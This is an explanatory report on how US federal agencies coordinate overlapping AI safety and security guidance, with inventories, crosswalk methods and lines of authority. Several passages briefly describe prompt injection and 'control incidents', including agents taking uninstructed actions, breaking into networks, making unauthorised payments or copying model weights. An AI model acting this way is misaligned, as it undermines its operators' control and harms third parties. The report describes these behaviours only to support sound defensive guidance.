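# Coordinating United States Federal Guidance on AI Safety and Security

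## Which federal bodies advise on AI safety and security, and how their advice can clash

Several United States government agencies publish advice on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe and secure. Safety here means that a system does not harm people through error, malfunction or misuse. Security means that outsiders cannot steal the system, tamper with it or use it to break into other systems. Agencies coordinate to keep their advice from repeating or contradicting one another's. Most of this work consists of finding out what guidance already exists, agreeing who writes what, and using the same terms for the same things. It also includes agreeing on a common position before federal staff help private and international bodies draft technical standards.

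No single federal agency is in charge of AI safety and security. The agencies that advise on it had older responsibilities, such as measurement, network defence or bank supervision, and each began by writing for the readers it already had. Those groups of readers overlap. For example, a hospital that installs a chatbot is a software customer, an operator of critical infrastructure and a keeper of patient records, and a different federal office has advice for it in each role.

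### The bodies and their readers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes guidance for almost anyone, including companies, schools, local governments and other agencies, but it does not regulate. Its best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which Congress asked for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, describes the framework as a voluntary aid to managing the risks of AI systems.

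NIST houses a smaller centre, now called CAISSI, whose main readers are the companies that build the most capable systems. The centre's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and help write guidelines. They also work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Their brief for this joint work covers testing methods but not keeping the agencies' published advice consistent.

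The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the owners of power grids, water systems, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Its AI publications include guidelines for the makers of any AI system, advice for organisations that run systems developed by others, and a playbook for firms willing to share security information. CISA produced much of this work jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) or foreign partners.

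The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects national security systems, the government computers that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. Its AI security centre, opened in 2023, writes mainly for the owners of those systems and for defence companies, but has begun to address a wider public. It worked with CAISSI and CISA to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). *Key Practices* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

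The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the Executive Office of the President, addresses its AI guidance only to federal agencies. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The purchasing memorandum affects companies indirectly, when an agency puts OMB's terms into a contract.

The Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, issues guidance to its military and civilian staff and its contractors. Sector regulators advise the businesses they supervise. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers of medical devices that contain AI. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advise banks on the mathematical models they use to lend and to detect fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory reliability rules for electric utilities,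 including some on cybersecurity.

The number of federal bodies advising on AI is still growing. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) covered the launch of a new White House body in autumn 2026, and by December that body had announced guidance on corporate compliance. Several bodies can also share a single task. Under Executive Order 14409, six officials and agencies jointly design one voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

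### Matching old names to new ones

A change in official vocabulary makes these documents harder to find. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a machine that outperforms the best human minds. The official term is far broader and covers even spam filters. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people.

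Under the order, existing statutes, regulations, contracts and other issued documents keep their wording until someone amends them, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The President's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of the new term. Agencies have no deadline for switching, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes, which helps explain why both terms are still in use. Giella found a State Department page that opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

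Some of the bodies changed their names as well, and one of them had already done so.

| Body | Earlier names | Current name |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI centre | AI Safety Institute (2023 to June 2025); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025 to autumn 2026) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| NSA's AI centre | AI Security Center (AISC) | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) |
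| NIST's consortium of outside organisations | AI Safety Consortium (to May 2026) | AI Consortium |

The 2025 change affected the institute's role as well as its name. When NIST (2025) announced it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was recasting the institute as a contact point for industry, and "safety" was dropped from the name. The 2026 change was mostly one of wording, since the centre's current tasks closely follow those Lutnick set. The new name was in use by 16 October 2026, when the key practices on incidents came out, and NSA (2026) used its own centre's new name when announcing the same document. The National (2026) reported that the consortium, a separate group easily confused with the centre, had dropped "safety" from its name four months before the order to reflect new goals of innovation and adoption.

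A document's date does not reliably show which term it uses, because agencies retitle live web pages but leave finished documents as they were. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer, was written more than two years before the order but now has the new term in its title. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new heading within a day of the order but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. A thorough search has to use both terms and all three names of the NIST centre.

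The split also affects organisations outside government. State laws, contracts and company policies still use "AI", so Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, expects them to manage two vocabularies that cover the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in others.

### Advice, orders and standards

Guidance is published advice that readers have no legal duty to follow. The AI Risk Management Framework and the ten practices on incidents are both guidance.

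A binding directive is an instruction that federal agencies must obey. CISA issues binding operational directives to civilian agencies. One, from November 2021, ordered them to fix, by set dates, any software flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers were already exploiting. These directives do not apply to private companies or national security systems, though a water utility, for example, may treat one as advice and choose to follow it. OMB's memoranda are also binding on agencies, although OMB calls them "guidance", which misleads many outsiders.

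A voluntary consensus standard is a technical specification that interested parties agree on in an open process, usually under a private body. Nobody must use it unless a law or contract requires it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, is an example. Despite NIST's name, few of its AI publications are standards in this sense. Its staff write them, take public comments and decide on the final text. (NIST does also produce Federal Information Processing Standards, which bind federal agencies, so the word "standard" on a cover settles very little.)

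Voluntary advice often becomes binding later, most directly through contracts. NIST publishes a set of recommended security requirements, Special Publication 800-171, for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers. NIST cannot make any company adopt them, but since the end of 2017 Department of Defense contracts have obliged suppliers that hold such information to meet them. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification scheme under which many suppliers must also pass an outside assessment. A firm that misstates its compliance may face a fraud claim.

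Something similar could happen with tests of AI models. NIST has announced an agreement between its AI centre and the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, to support evaluating AI systems during federal procurement. Developers can currently choose whether to have their models tested. If a purchasing office comes to rely on the results, a developer that wants federal customers will find it harder to decline.

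Audits add a subtler pressure to follow federal recommendations, because auditors need a standard to assess against and a published federal framework is the obvious choice. For example, the inspectors general who review agencies' information security each year organise their questions around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An organisation may have good reasons for not following a recommendation, but once an auditor asks about it, someone has to document and defend those reasons.

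Regulators' expectations work in much the same way. The FDA marks its guidance as nonbinding and accepts other approaches that satisfy the law. But a device maker that takes another approach must persuade the FDA's reviewers that it works, which takes time, so most would rather follow the guidance. Banks had the same experience with the 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency, because examiners based their questions on it.

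State legislators can also give federal advice legal weight. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. (A profile is a selection and ranking of a general framework's outcomes for one technology or sector.)

The same NIST recommendation may thus be optional for a bakery, a contract term for a maker of missile parts, and something examiners ask a bank about. An agency that drafts "voluntary" advice cannot know in advance how binding it will become, which is a good reason to check the advice against other agencies' texts before publication, while it is still easy to change.

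### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and conflict

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has standard terms for what goes wrong when several agencies work on one subject. It set them out in a 2015 guide, *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*.

Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one office within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and that service to the public could be improved. Advice on AI in critical infrastructure is fragmented in this sense. According to the House Science Committee, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST's AI centre and the Department of Homeland Security the task of strengthening cybersecurity in critical infrastructure. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, has its own AI publications, and NIST has separately proposed a profile of its risk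 framework for critical infrastructure, so a water company has to gather advice from several sources.

Agencies or programmes overlap when they have similar goals, use similar methods or serve similar people. Federal work on AI incidents overlaps at least mildly. The key practices of October 2026 cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. On 2 November, little more than two weeks later, NIST's cybersecurity programme announced a report on incident management in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report grew out of a May workshop with more than 400 participants and records their views, whereas the October document recommends practices. But NIST also plans new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, along with work on monitoring and evidence, and the October practices already advise developers on all of these. NIST contributed to both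 documents, so it is well placed to coordinate the two efforts.

Duplication is narrower. It occurs when two or more agencies or programmes do the same thing, or provide the same service, for the same people. For example, if CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services each published the same list of questions for hospitals to ask chatbot vendors, hospitals would gain nothing from the second list, and vendors would fill in two forms.

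GAO recognises that some subjects are large or specialised enough to need several agencies, so it does not treat all overlap as waste. For example, the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that the FDA does not, and nurses and network engineers need different guidance.

Two pieces of advice conflict when a reader cannot fully follow both, or when following one increases a risk that the other is meant to reduce. GAO's three terms do not cover this problem. Record-keeping is the usual example. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the NSA, CISA and their partners, advises organisations to log a model's inputs and outputs so that staff can spot an attack and reconstruct it afterwards. One of the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is also to collect, retain and analyse evidence. But NIST's 2010 guide to protecting personal information advises organisations to collect and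 keep only the personal information they strictly need. When a doctor types a patient's history into a chatbot, the prompt is both security evidence and personal information. Keeping every prompt creates a second set of medical records that could be stolen, while deleting them all may leave investigators without evidence of an attack.

The contradiction is less serious than it looks. Security is a legitimate need, so a hospital could keep full prompts for a short period, restrict who may read them, and then retain only the time, the account and a version with the names removed. But there is no agreement on how many days to keep full prompts, which fields to retain or whose permission is needed, so two hospitals can read the same federal texts carefully and arrive at different rules. Many apparent conflicts are probably similar, in that each agency's advice is sensible on its own but nobody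 is responsible for reconciling it with the other's.

The frequency of such problems is harder to establish. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that multiple experts named fragmented regulatory approaches as a key challenge for people who use AI to defend networks. It lists harmonising cybersecurity requirements among 16 options for policymakers. This evidence is informed opinion from interviews and a meeting of several days, and it concerns requirements more than advice. It supports the view that practitioners feel the problem, but it does not measure how often federal documents disagree.

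### The reader who has to reconcile them

Reconciling the guidance is left mostly to readers. A hospital's compliance officer must find the relevant documents, under old and new names, decide which were written with hospitals in mind, and work out whether "monitoring" in one means the same as "logging" in another. Where the texts differ, the officer picks a rule, often the stricter one to be safe, and records why. Picking the stricter rule doesn't work in the logging case, because the rule that is strictest on security protects privacy least.

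The work of comparing documents grows faster than the number of documents. Five documents make ten pairs to compare, and ten make 45. If someone has already mapped each document to one common list, the hospital needs only one comparison per document. Revisions mean repeating some of this work. For example, the Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework, and anyone with an internal policy based on the framework would have to recheck that policy after such a change.

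An electric utility has less freedom than a hospital to choose which guidance to follow, because some of its cybersecurity rules are mandatory and it must fit the voluntary AI advice around them. A defence contractor may have a NIST publication written into its contract, advice from the NSA, and a commercial customer who wants an ISO certificate. Large firms employ people to handle these documents, but a rural hospital or a forty-person machine shop has perhaps one employee to read much the same material. The agency that published the advice does not account for that employee's time in its budget.

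## Listing and mapping the guidance that already exists

Before drafting new guidance, an agency can compare the existing documents itself and save its readers much of that work. It starts with an inventory, which lists the documents and basic facts about each. For documents on similar topics, it then makes a crosswalk, a table showing which recommendations correspond and how closely.

### What an inventory records

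A list of titles and links omits most of what readers need to know about existing guidance. CISA keeps a public list of its own and joint AI publications. As of September 2025, the list described each publication in a sentence or two but had no fields for status or planned revision. It included the *CISA Roadmap for AI*, a plan for the agency's own work, alongside advice for outsiders. Readers would have had to open every document to check for duplication.

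An inventory meant for coordination needs eight fields:

- issuer: every agency that signed the document, with the lead agency first
- audience: the readers the issuer had in mind, with any secondary audience kept separate
- system type: any AI system, a generative model, an agent, or AI in one kind of equipment
- life-cycle stage: design, training, testing, deployment, operation or retirement
- legal force: guidance, binding directive, voluntary consensus standard, or none (for a consultation or work programme)
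- status: announced, draft, final, superseded or withdrawn, with the date when someone last checked
- date: the date of that version, not of the latest edit to its web page
- next revision: the expected date, or the event that would prompt one

Document numbers are also worth recording, but they cannot replace the other fields because they change. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning was numbered AI 100-2. The November 2026 draft of the next edition is numbered SP 2400-102, so a search for the old number could miss it.

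### Guidance on securing AI agents, as of December 2026

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending email or buying things, with limited human supervision. Most federal guidance written specifically for agents dates from 2026, and much of it is unfinished, so the status field is especially important for these entries.

Two parts of NIST opened separate consultations on agents within weeks of each other. In January NIST's AI centre asked for information on measuring and improving the security of agents, with replies due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). On 5 February the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with companies, published a concept paper on how an organisation can identify each agent and control what it may do. The paper,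 *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), was open for comment until 2 April (NIST, 2026).

The consultations overlapped. The concept paper included questions on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the AI centre was asking about threats specific to agents, so a company with views on prompt injection had reason to respond to both. NIST (2026) told an advisory committee in March that the centre had received about 400 submissions. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference session.

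NIST connected the two consultations on 17 February, when it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative and invited people to contribute through either one. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's AI centre runs the initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), staff hold technical meetings and look for gaps in existing standards, then write voluntary guidelines to inform industry's own standards work. The initiative is a work programme, so a developer cannot comply with it. Its row in an inventory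 mainly points to the documents it is due to produce. In March, NIST listed guidelines on agent security among them.

The identity work has moved slowly. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of the replies to the AI centre, found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. NIST staff have since published two blog posts. Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future* in August, and Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. In mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still marked "Soliciting Comments". The centre had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but had not yet released the draft project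 description. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis, which suits a fast-moving subject but makes the status field harder to fill in, because no closing date marks a text as settled.

NIST is also preparing overlays for several uses of AI. An overlay is a set of additions and changes to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. According to the identity-management firm IDMWORKS, two of the five planned overlays cover agents, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released the new draft taxonomy of attacks, which focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately.

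Other agencies have published less guidance specifically on AI agents. Australian, American and other agencies jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026, and NIST, NSA and CISA published their key practices in October 2026. Two older documents, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, cover AI systems generally. The Tailoring Guide adapts the department's usual process for approving computer systems.

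| Document or programme | Issuer | Main audience | System and stage | Legal force | Date and status | Next revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Standards bodies and developers | Agents, all stages | None (work programme) | Launched 17 February 2026 | Agent security guidelines, listed as upcoming in March 2026 |
| Agent identity concept paper | NCCoE | Organisations that deploy agents | Agents, deployment and operation | None (consultation) | Draft, 5 February 2026; still taking comments in November | Draft project description, no date |
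| Control overlays for AI | NIST | Users of NIST's control catalogue | Five uses of AI, two of them agents | Guidance, once final | Draft outline, January 2026 | Full overlays, no date |
| Key practices on incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Agents, training and testing | Guidance | Version 1.0, 16 October 2026 | No date; incident severity scores listed as future work |
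| Taxonomy of attacks | NIST | Designers, developers, deployers and evaluators | Machine learning and agents, all stages | Guidance, once final | Draft, 9 November 2026 | Final edition, after comments close on 18 December |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian, American and other agencies | Organisations adopting agents | Agents, deployment | Guidance | Final, May 2026 | No date |
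| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA, CISA and partners | Organisations running AI built by others | Any AI, deployment and operation | Guidance | Final, April 2024 | No date |
| *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* | Department of Defense | Staff and contractors who secure its systems | Any AI, all stages | Guidance | Final, 2025 | No date |

Half of these rows list finished guidance, and only two of the finished documents are specifically about agents. Those two are less likely to duplicate each other than their subjects suggest, because one is for organisations that train and test agents and the other is for organisations that adopt them. An agency planning its own advice on agent identity would do better to join the NCCoE project, which is still open, than to publish something the project may soon contradict. The last column is the weakest because agencies rarely commit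 to revision dates, so other agencies cannot easily time their own work to fit.

### How to make a crosswalk

NIST set out a method for mapping guidance documents to one another in its Internal Report 8477 of February 2024. It also runs an online catalogue, the National Online Informative References Program, where organisations submit finished mappings for others to use.

The mapper (usually a small team) first breaks each document into statements that each recommend one action. Published recommendations often combine several actions. For example, one item in the October 2026 key practices advises developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. A developer could do either without the other, so the item needs two rows. Each statement keeps any conditions attached to it, because advice to do something "where possible" is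 weaker than advice to do it always.

The mapper also writes down what the mapping is for. A hospital that wants to know whether following one document will satisfy another needs strict labels, while an agency checking a draft for repetition can use looser ones. The purpose also determines whether the mapper compares statements by their wording, their meaning or the result of carrying them out, which are the options in NIST's method. Two statements that match on one basis may not match on another.

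Each pair of statements then receives one of five labels. Two statements are equal if they cover exactly the same thing. "Log every purchase an agent makes" is a subset of "log every action an agent takes", and the second statement is a superset of the first. Statements intersect if they share some content but each also covers something the other doesn't. If they share nothing, they are unrelated.

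A mapper can easily mistake intersecting definitions of "incident" for equal ones. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An older NIST definition of a cybersecurity incident covers threats to information and computer systems, and breaches of security policy. An agent that breaks into another company's network unprompted causes both kinds of incident. The three agencies give unauthorised payments as an example of a control incident that falls outside cybersecurity. If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the attack is a cybersecurity incident but not primarily a control incident. NIST's workshop report uses "SI incident" even more broadly, to include attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction. A company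 that counted its incidents under each of these definitions could get three different totals.

The five labels show how much two statements share, but not whether a reader can follow both. Suppose agency A tells organisations to keep an agent's full prompts for at least 180 days, and agency B tells organisations to delete them within 30 days. A mapper who compares subjects will label the pair "intersecting", which looks like partial agreement. A mapper who compares permitted actions will find no retention period that satisfies both and label the pair "unrelated". That looks like a gap, and someone may try to fill it by copying B's rule into A's document.

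Conflict therefore needs its own label. NIST's report includes one, "contrary", but in a separate style of mapping that records whether one statement supports another. A team using the five labels above has to add "contrary", preferably with a note on when the conflict arises. For example, the 180-day and 30-day rules conflict only where both agencies' advice applies to the same prompts.

### A worked example

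Suppose agency A has published 20 recommendations on securing agents and agency B has published 15. For simplicity, assume that no recommendation matches more than one on the other list. Comparing the lists shows how much of B's advice an organisation already follows if it follows all of A's. There are 300 possible pairs, but sorting both lists by topic quickly rules out most of them.

| B's recommendation, compared with A's | Number | Does following A cover it? |
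|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | Yes |
| Subset (narrower) | 3 | Yes |
| Superset (broader) | 2 | Partly |
| Intersecting | 1 | Partly |
| Conflict | 1 | No, it rules it out |
| No counterpart | 3 | No |

Following A fully covers 8 of B's 15 recommendations, or 53 per cent. Adding the three partial matches raises the figure to 73 per cent, and counting every pair on a shared subject, including the one that conflicts, raises it to 80 per cent. Any of these figures could be reported as "coverage", but only the 53 per cent figure measures what the mapper set out to find.

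An organisation that follows B, by contrast, fully covers 7 of A's 20 recommendations, or 35 per cent. Five are in the equal pairs, and B's two broader recommendations cover the other two. Another eight of A's recommendations have no counterpart in B.

These sums are valid only if a "broader" statement is more demanding, but often it is only vaguer. "Protect credentials" is broader than "give each agent a credential that expires when its task ends", but an organisation could protect credentials in many ways without making them expire. NIST's template for submitted mappings has a separate yes-or-no column for whether one statement fulfils the other, and a mapper who leaves it blank will probably overstate coverage.

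Someone who knows both audiences has to interpret the gaps. B's three unmatched recommendations might concern contracts with vendors, which A's readers do not need if they build their own agents. But if the recommendations concern shutting down an agent that misbehaves, A probably lacks guidance its readers need.

Only the two rules on keeping prompts conflict. Keeping prompts for 90 days would break both. The compromise open to a hospital, keeping full prompts for 30 days and a version without names for 180, would work here too, but A's text would have to change to allow it. The person mapping the guidance has no authority to make that change and should report the conflict to both agencies rather than choose one rule over the other.

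### Twelve documents and one common reference

Comparing each pair of twelve documents directly takes 66 crosswalks (12 × 11 ÷ 2), while mapping each document to a common reference takes only 12. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework often serves as that reference. Its current version lists 106 security outcomes, each with a short code.

Using a common reference reduces the first round of work less than those totals suggest. If each document has 20 recommendations, 66 direct crosswalks involve 26,400 possible comparisons, and 12 crosswalks to a list of 106 outcomes involve 25,440. The reference saves more work when documents are added or revised. A thirteenth document of the same length would add 4,800 possible comparisons under the direct method but 2,120 under the common reference. A revision to one of the original twelve would affect 11 direct crosswalks but only one to the reference.

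The October key practices include a partial crosswalk, because NIST, NSA and CISA put framework codes beside many of the recommendations. Under the first practice, on technical controls, eight of the ten recommendations have codes. One of the two without a code advises developers to give agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task. The framework may have a gap here, since people don't write such instructions for conventional security tools like firewalls.

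Three of the coded recommendations share the code PR.IR-01, which concerns protecting networks and computing environments from unauthorised access. One is the item on single-use infrastructure and communication between agents. Another advises developers to block channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The third limits an agent's network access, ideally to an approved list. If three agencies had each published one of these, a table of codes would make them look like the same advice, even though a developer could follow any one and ignore the other two.

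Partial matches to a reference item cannot prove that two documents agree. Two statements that both equal the item equal each other, and a statement that contains the item also contains any statement the item contains. But two statements that each cover part of the item may not overlap, and may even conflict. For example, the 180-day and 30-day rules would both fit under a general outcome on managing log records.

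NIST's online catalogue includes a tool that finds such indirect matches automatically, and NIST describes the results as a non-authoritative starting point. A sensible way to use any common reference is to narrow thousands of possible pairs to a short list, which a person then compares directly.

### Mapping threats to controls

A crosswalk between guidance documents can miss a danger that all of them omit. Mapping from threats can expose such omissions. *SAFE-AI*, by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at MITRE (2025), links threats against AI systems to the security controls that reduce them. MITRE is a nonprofit research organisation that also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The controls come from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that federal agencies already apply to their computer systems.

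Their framework divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the platform (the operating system and other software), the model itself, and the data used to train and tune it. Every risk must be addressed in at least one element. Kressel and colleagues found that the right advice for the same control often differs between elements. For instance, restricting access to a server and restricting access to a training dataset both come under access control, but they involve different checks. A crosswalk that maps guidance only to a control's code would miss that difference.

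*SAFE-AI* also includes interview questions for security assessors and discusses the risk that remains after controls are in place. It covers security but not fairness, explainability or reliability, and it does not represent an official government position. An agency could still use its method by listing the threats first, then marking which existing documents address each one. A threat that no document addresses would be a better reason to write new guidance than another agency having just published some.

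### The case for a shared hub

Building inventories and crosswalks competes with other security work for money and staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) tried to rank these competing options. The security company Irregular and the research institute RAND ran the study, with contributors from several other organisations.

The team interviewed five experts, out of 30 it had invited, to help draw up a list of possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted existing public efforts with the same aim. The team combined the results in a formula:

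cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which is assumed to share the credit equally with those already under way.

A hub for AI security resources came first in the published ranking, technical security standards came seventh, and a shared taxonomy came ninth. That ranking omits auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score and appear in the paper's list of the most important projects. With auditing protocols included, standards came eighth and the taxonomy tenth. The proposed hub would be broader than an inventory of guidance because it would also hold tools and training material. It would also be more selective, since its curators would choose what practitioners find useful, while an inventory meant to expose duplication has to include mediocre documents too.

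The hub ranked first because it looked cheap and neglected, even though its importance score of 8.75 was the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. Standards scored 32.5. A few people's opinions could also change the scores considerably. The team converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single top rating among 12 people would add 8.3 points to an average, nearly the hub's whole score. Counting one more existing hub could have lowered its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to as low as about 1.15. These results are reasonable grounds for trying a small hub but weak grounds for funding a large one.

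The paper discloses that several contributors have a financial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. Irregular's staff helped design the method, and the disclosure lists the expansion of AI security standards among the recommendations that could enlarge the company's market. Another contributor co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The disclosure doesn't link the hub or the taxonomy to anyone's business, so the conflict matters more for the ranking of standards.

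Gekker and colleagues recommend a living glossary that records competing definitions rather than forcing everyone to accept one too soon. "AI security", for example, can mean protecting AI systems from attackers or the effect of AI on national security. Their reference list contains the kind of small mapping error an inventory should catch: it gives NIST's AI Risk Management Framework the report number ISO/IEC 42001, which belongs to a separate international standard.

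### Keeping the map current

A map of guidance starts to go out of date as soon as one of the documents it covers changes. Kressel and colleagues published *SAFE-AI* in April 2025, partly because NIST had not yet issued guidance for securing AI systems. Nine months later, NIST published its outline of AI overlays for the same control catalogue that *SAFE-AI* uses. The paper's threat mapping may still be useful, but its account of federal guidance is now out of date.

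The October 2026 key practices could become outdated in a similar way. They draw on the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and in November NIST listed an update to that guide among its areas for future work. A mapping to the November draft of the attack taxonomy could become outdated sooner, because NIST may rearrange the taxonomy after comments close on 18 December.

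Changes to a common reference are the most disruptive, since they can affect every crosswalk at once. When NIST replaced version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework in 2024, it reorganised the outcomes on access control and gave them new codes. Old mappings still had some use, but somebody had to check each one, since a code that still looks valid may have a different meaning in the new version.

Upkeep works best when the people who change a document also update its row and its crosswalk, because they know what they changed and why. In NIST's online programme, the organisation that submits a mapping is responsible for maintaining it. Federal agencies could adopt the same rule and treat the update as part of publishing a revision. One body, most naturally NIST, would still have to maintain the common reference, set the format and follow up on missing entries. If 12 agencies each revised one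 document every two years, they would have about six crosswalks to update a year. With direct crosswalks between every pair of documents, the same revisions would require up to 66 updates.

Some entries will still go out of date as staff leave and budgets shrink. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a hub start with one curator or a small team, show each entry's last review date, and mark outdated entries. A coordinator could also set a limit, perhaps a year, after which an unchecked crosswalk loses its "current" label. If no agency will commit to maintaining a crosswalk, publishing only the inventory is safer, because readers can see that a row is two years old but would have to compare the documents again to discover that an "equal" label is outdated.

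## Deciding which agency leads, and who settles disputes

A conflict like the one between the imagined 180-day and 30-day rules on keeping prompts can be resolved only if someone has the authority to change one of the documents. The law specifies who has that authority for prompts on a civilian agency's own computers, but not for prompts at a private hospital or bank, because several agencies may advise the same company and none outranks the others.

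### Who decides for federal systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and related laws divide information security work for civilian agencies among three bodies. OMB sets policy and oversees how agencies carry it out. NIST writes technical standards and guidelines, and the Secretary of Commerce can make the standards compulsory for federal systems. CISA, acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security, issues binding directives. Each agency head remains responsible for their agency's systems.

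The 2014 act also covers disagreements among the three. CISA's directives must carry out OMB's policies, and OMB may revise or repeal any that don't. In 2021, for example, OMB told agencies to keep most security logs readily searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. If CISA wanted agencies to delete those logs sooner, it would have to persuade OMB to change the policy. CISA must also consult NIST about any directive that implements NIST's work, and a directive may not conflict with a standard that the Commerce Secretary has made compulsory.

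The President sets a separate chain of command for national security systems. On 12 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), replacing a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the structure of the interagency Committee on National Security Systems and the role of the NSA's director as "National Manager" for these systems. The National Manager identifies new threats, advises the committee and can issue emergency directives, according to ASHE's *Administration releases memo on cybersecurity governance for national security systems*.

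The memorandum also links the two chains. According to the National Law Review (2026), national security systems must meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the committee provides otherwise, and the framework covers contractors that run such systems for an agency. A contractor with both kinds of system can therefore start from the same NIST standards for both, then check for the committee's exceptions.

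A civilian agency such as the State Department may also own both kinds of system. It answers to OMB and CISA for its ordinary computers, and to the committee and the National Manager for its classified ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) promises civilian agencies' classified systems a defence comparable to that of military systems.

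### What the law leaves open for private companies

NIST, CISA and the NSA may all advise organizations outside government, but no agency's advice takes priority over another's. All three could give a software company different advice on securing AI agents without breaking any law. CISA's directives to federal agencies cannot contradict NIST's compulsory standards, but that rule does not cover CISA's advice to hospitals.

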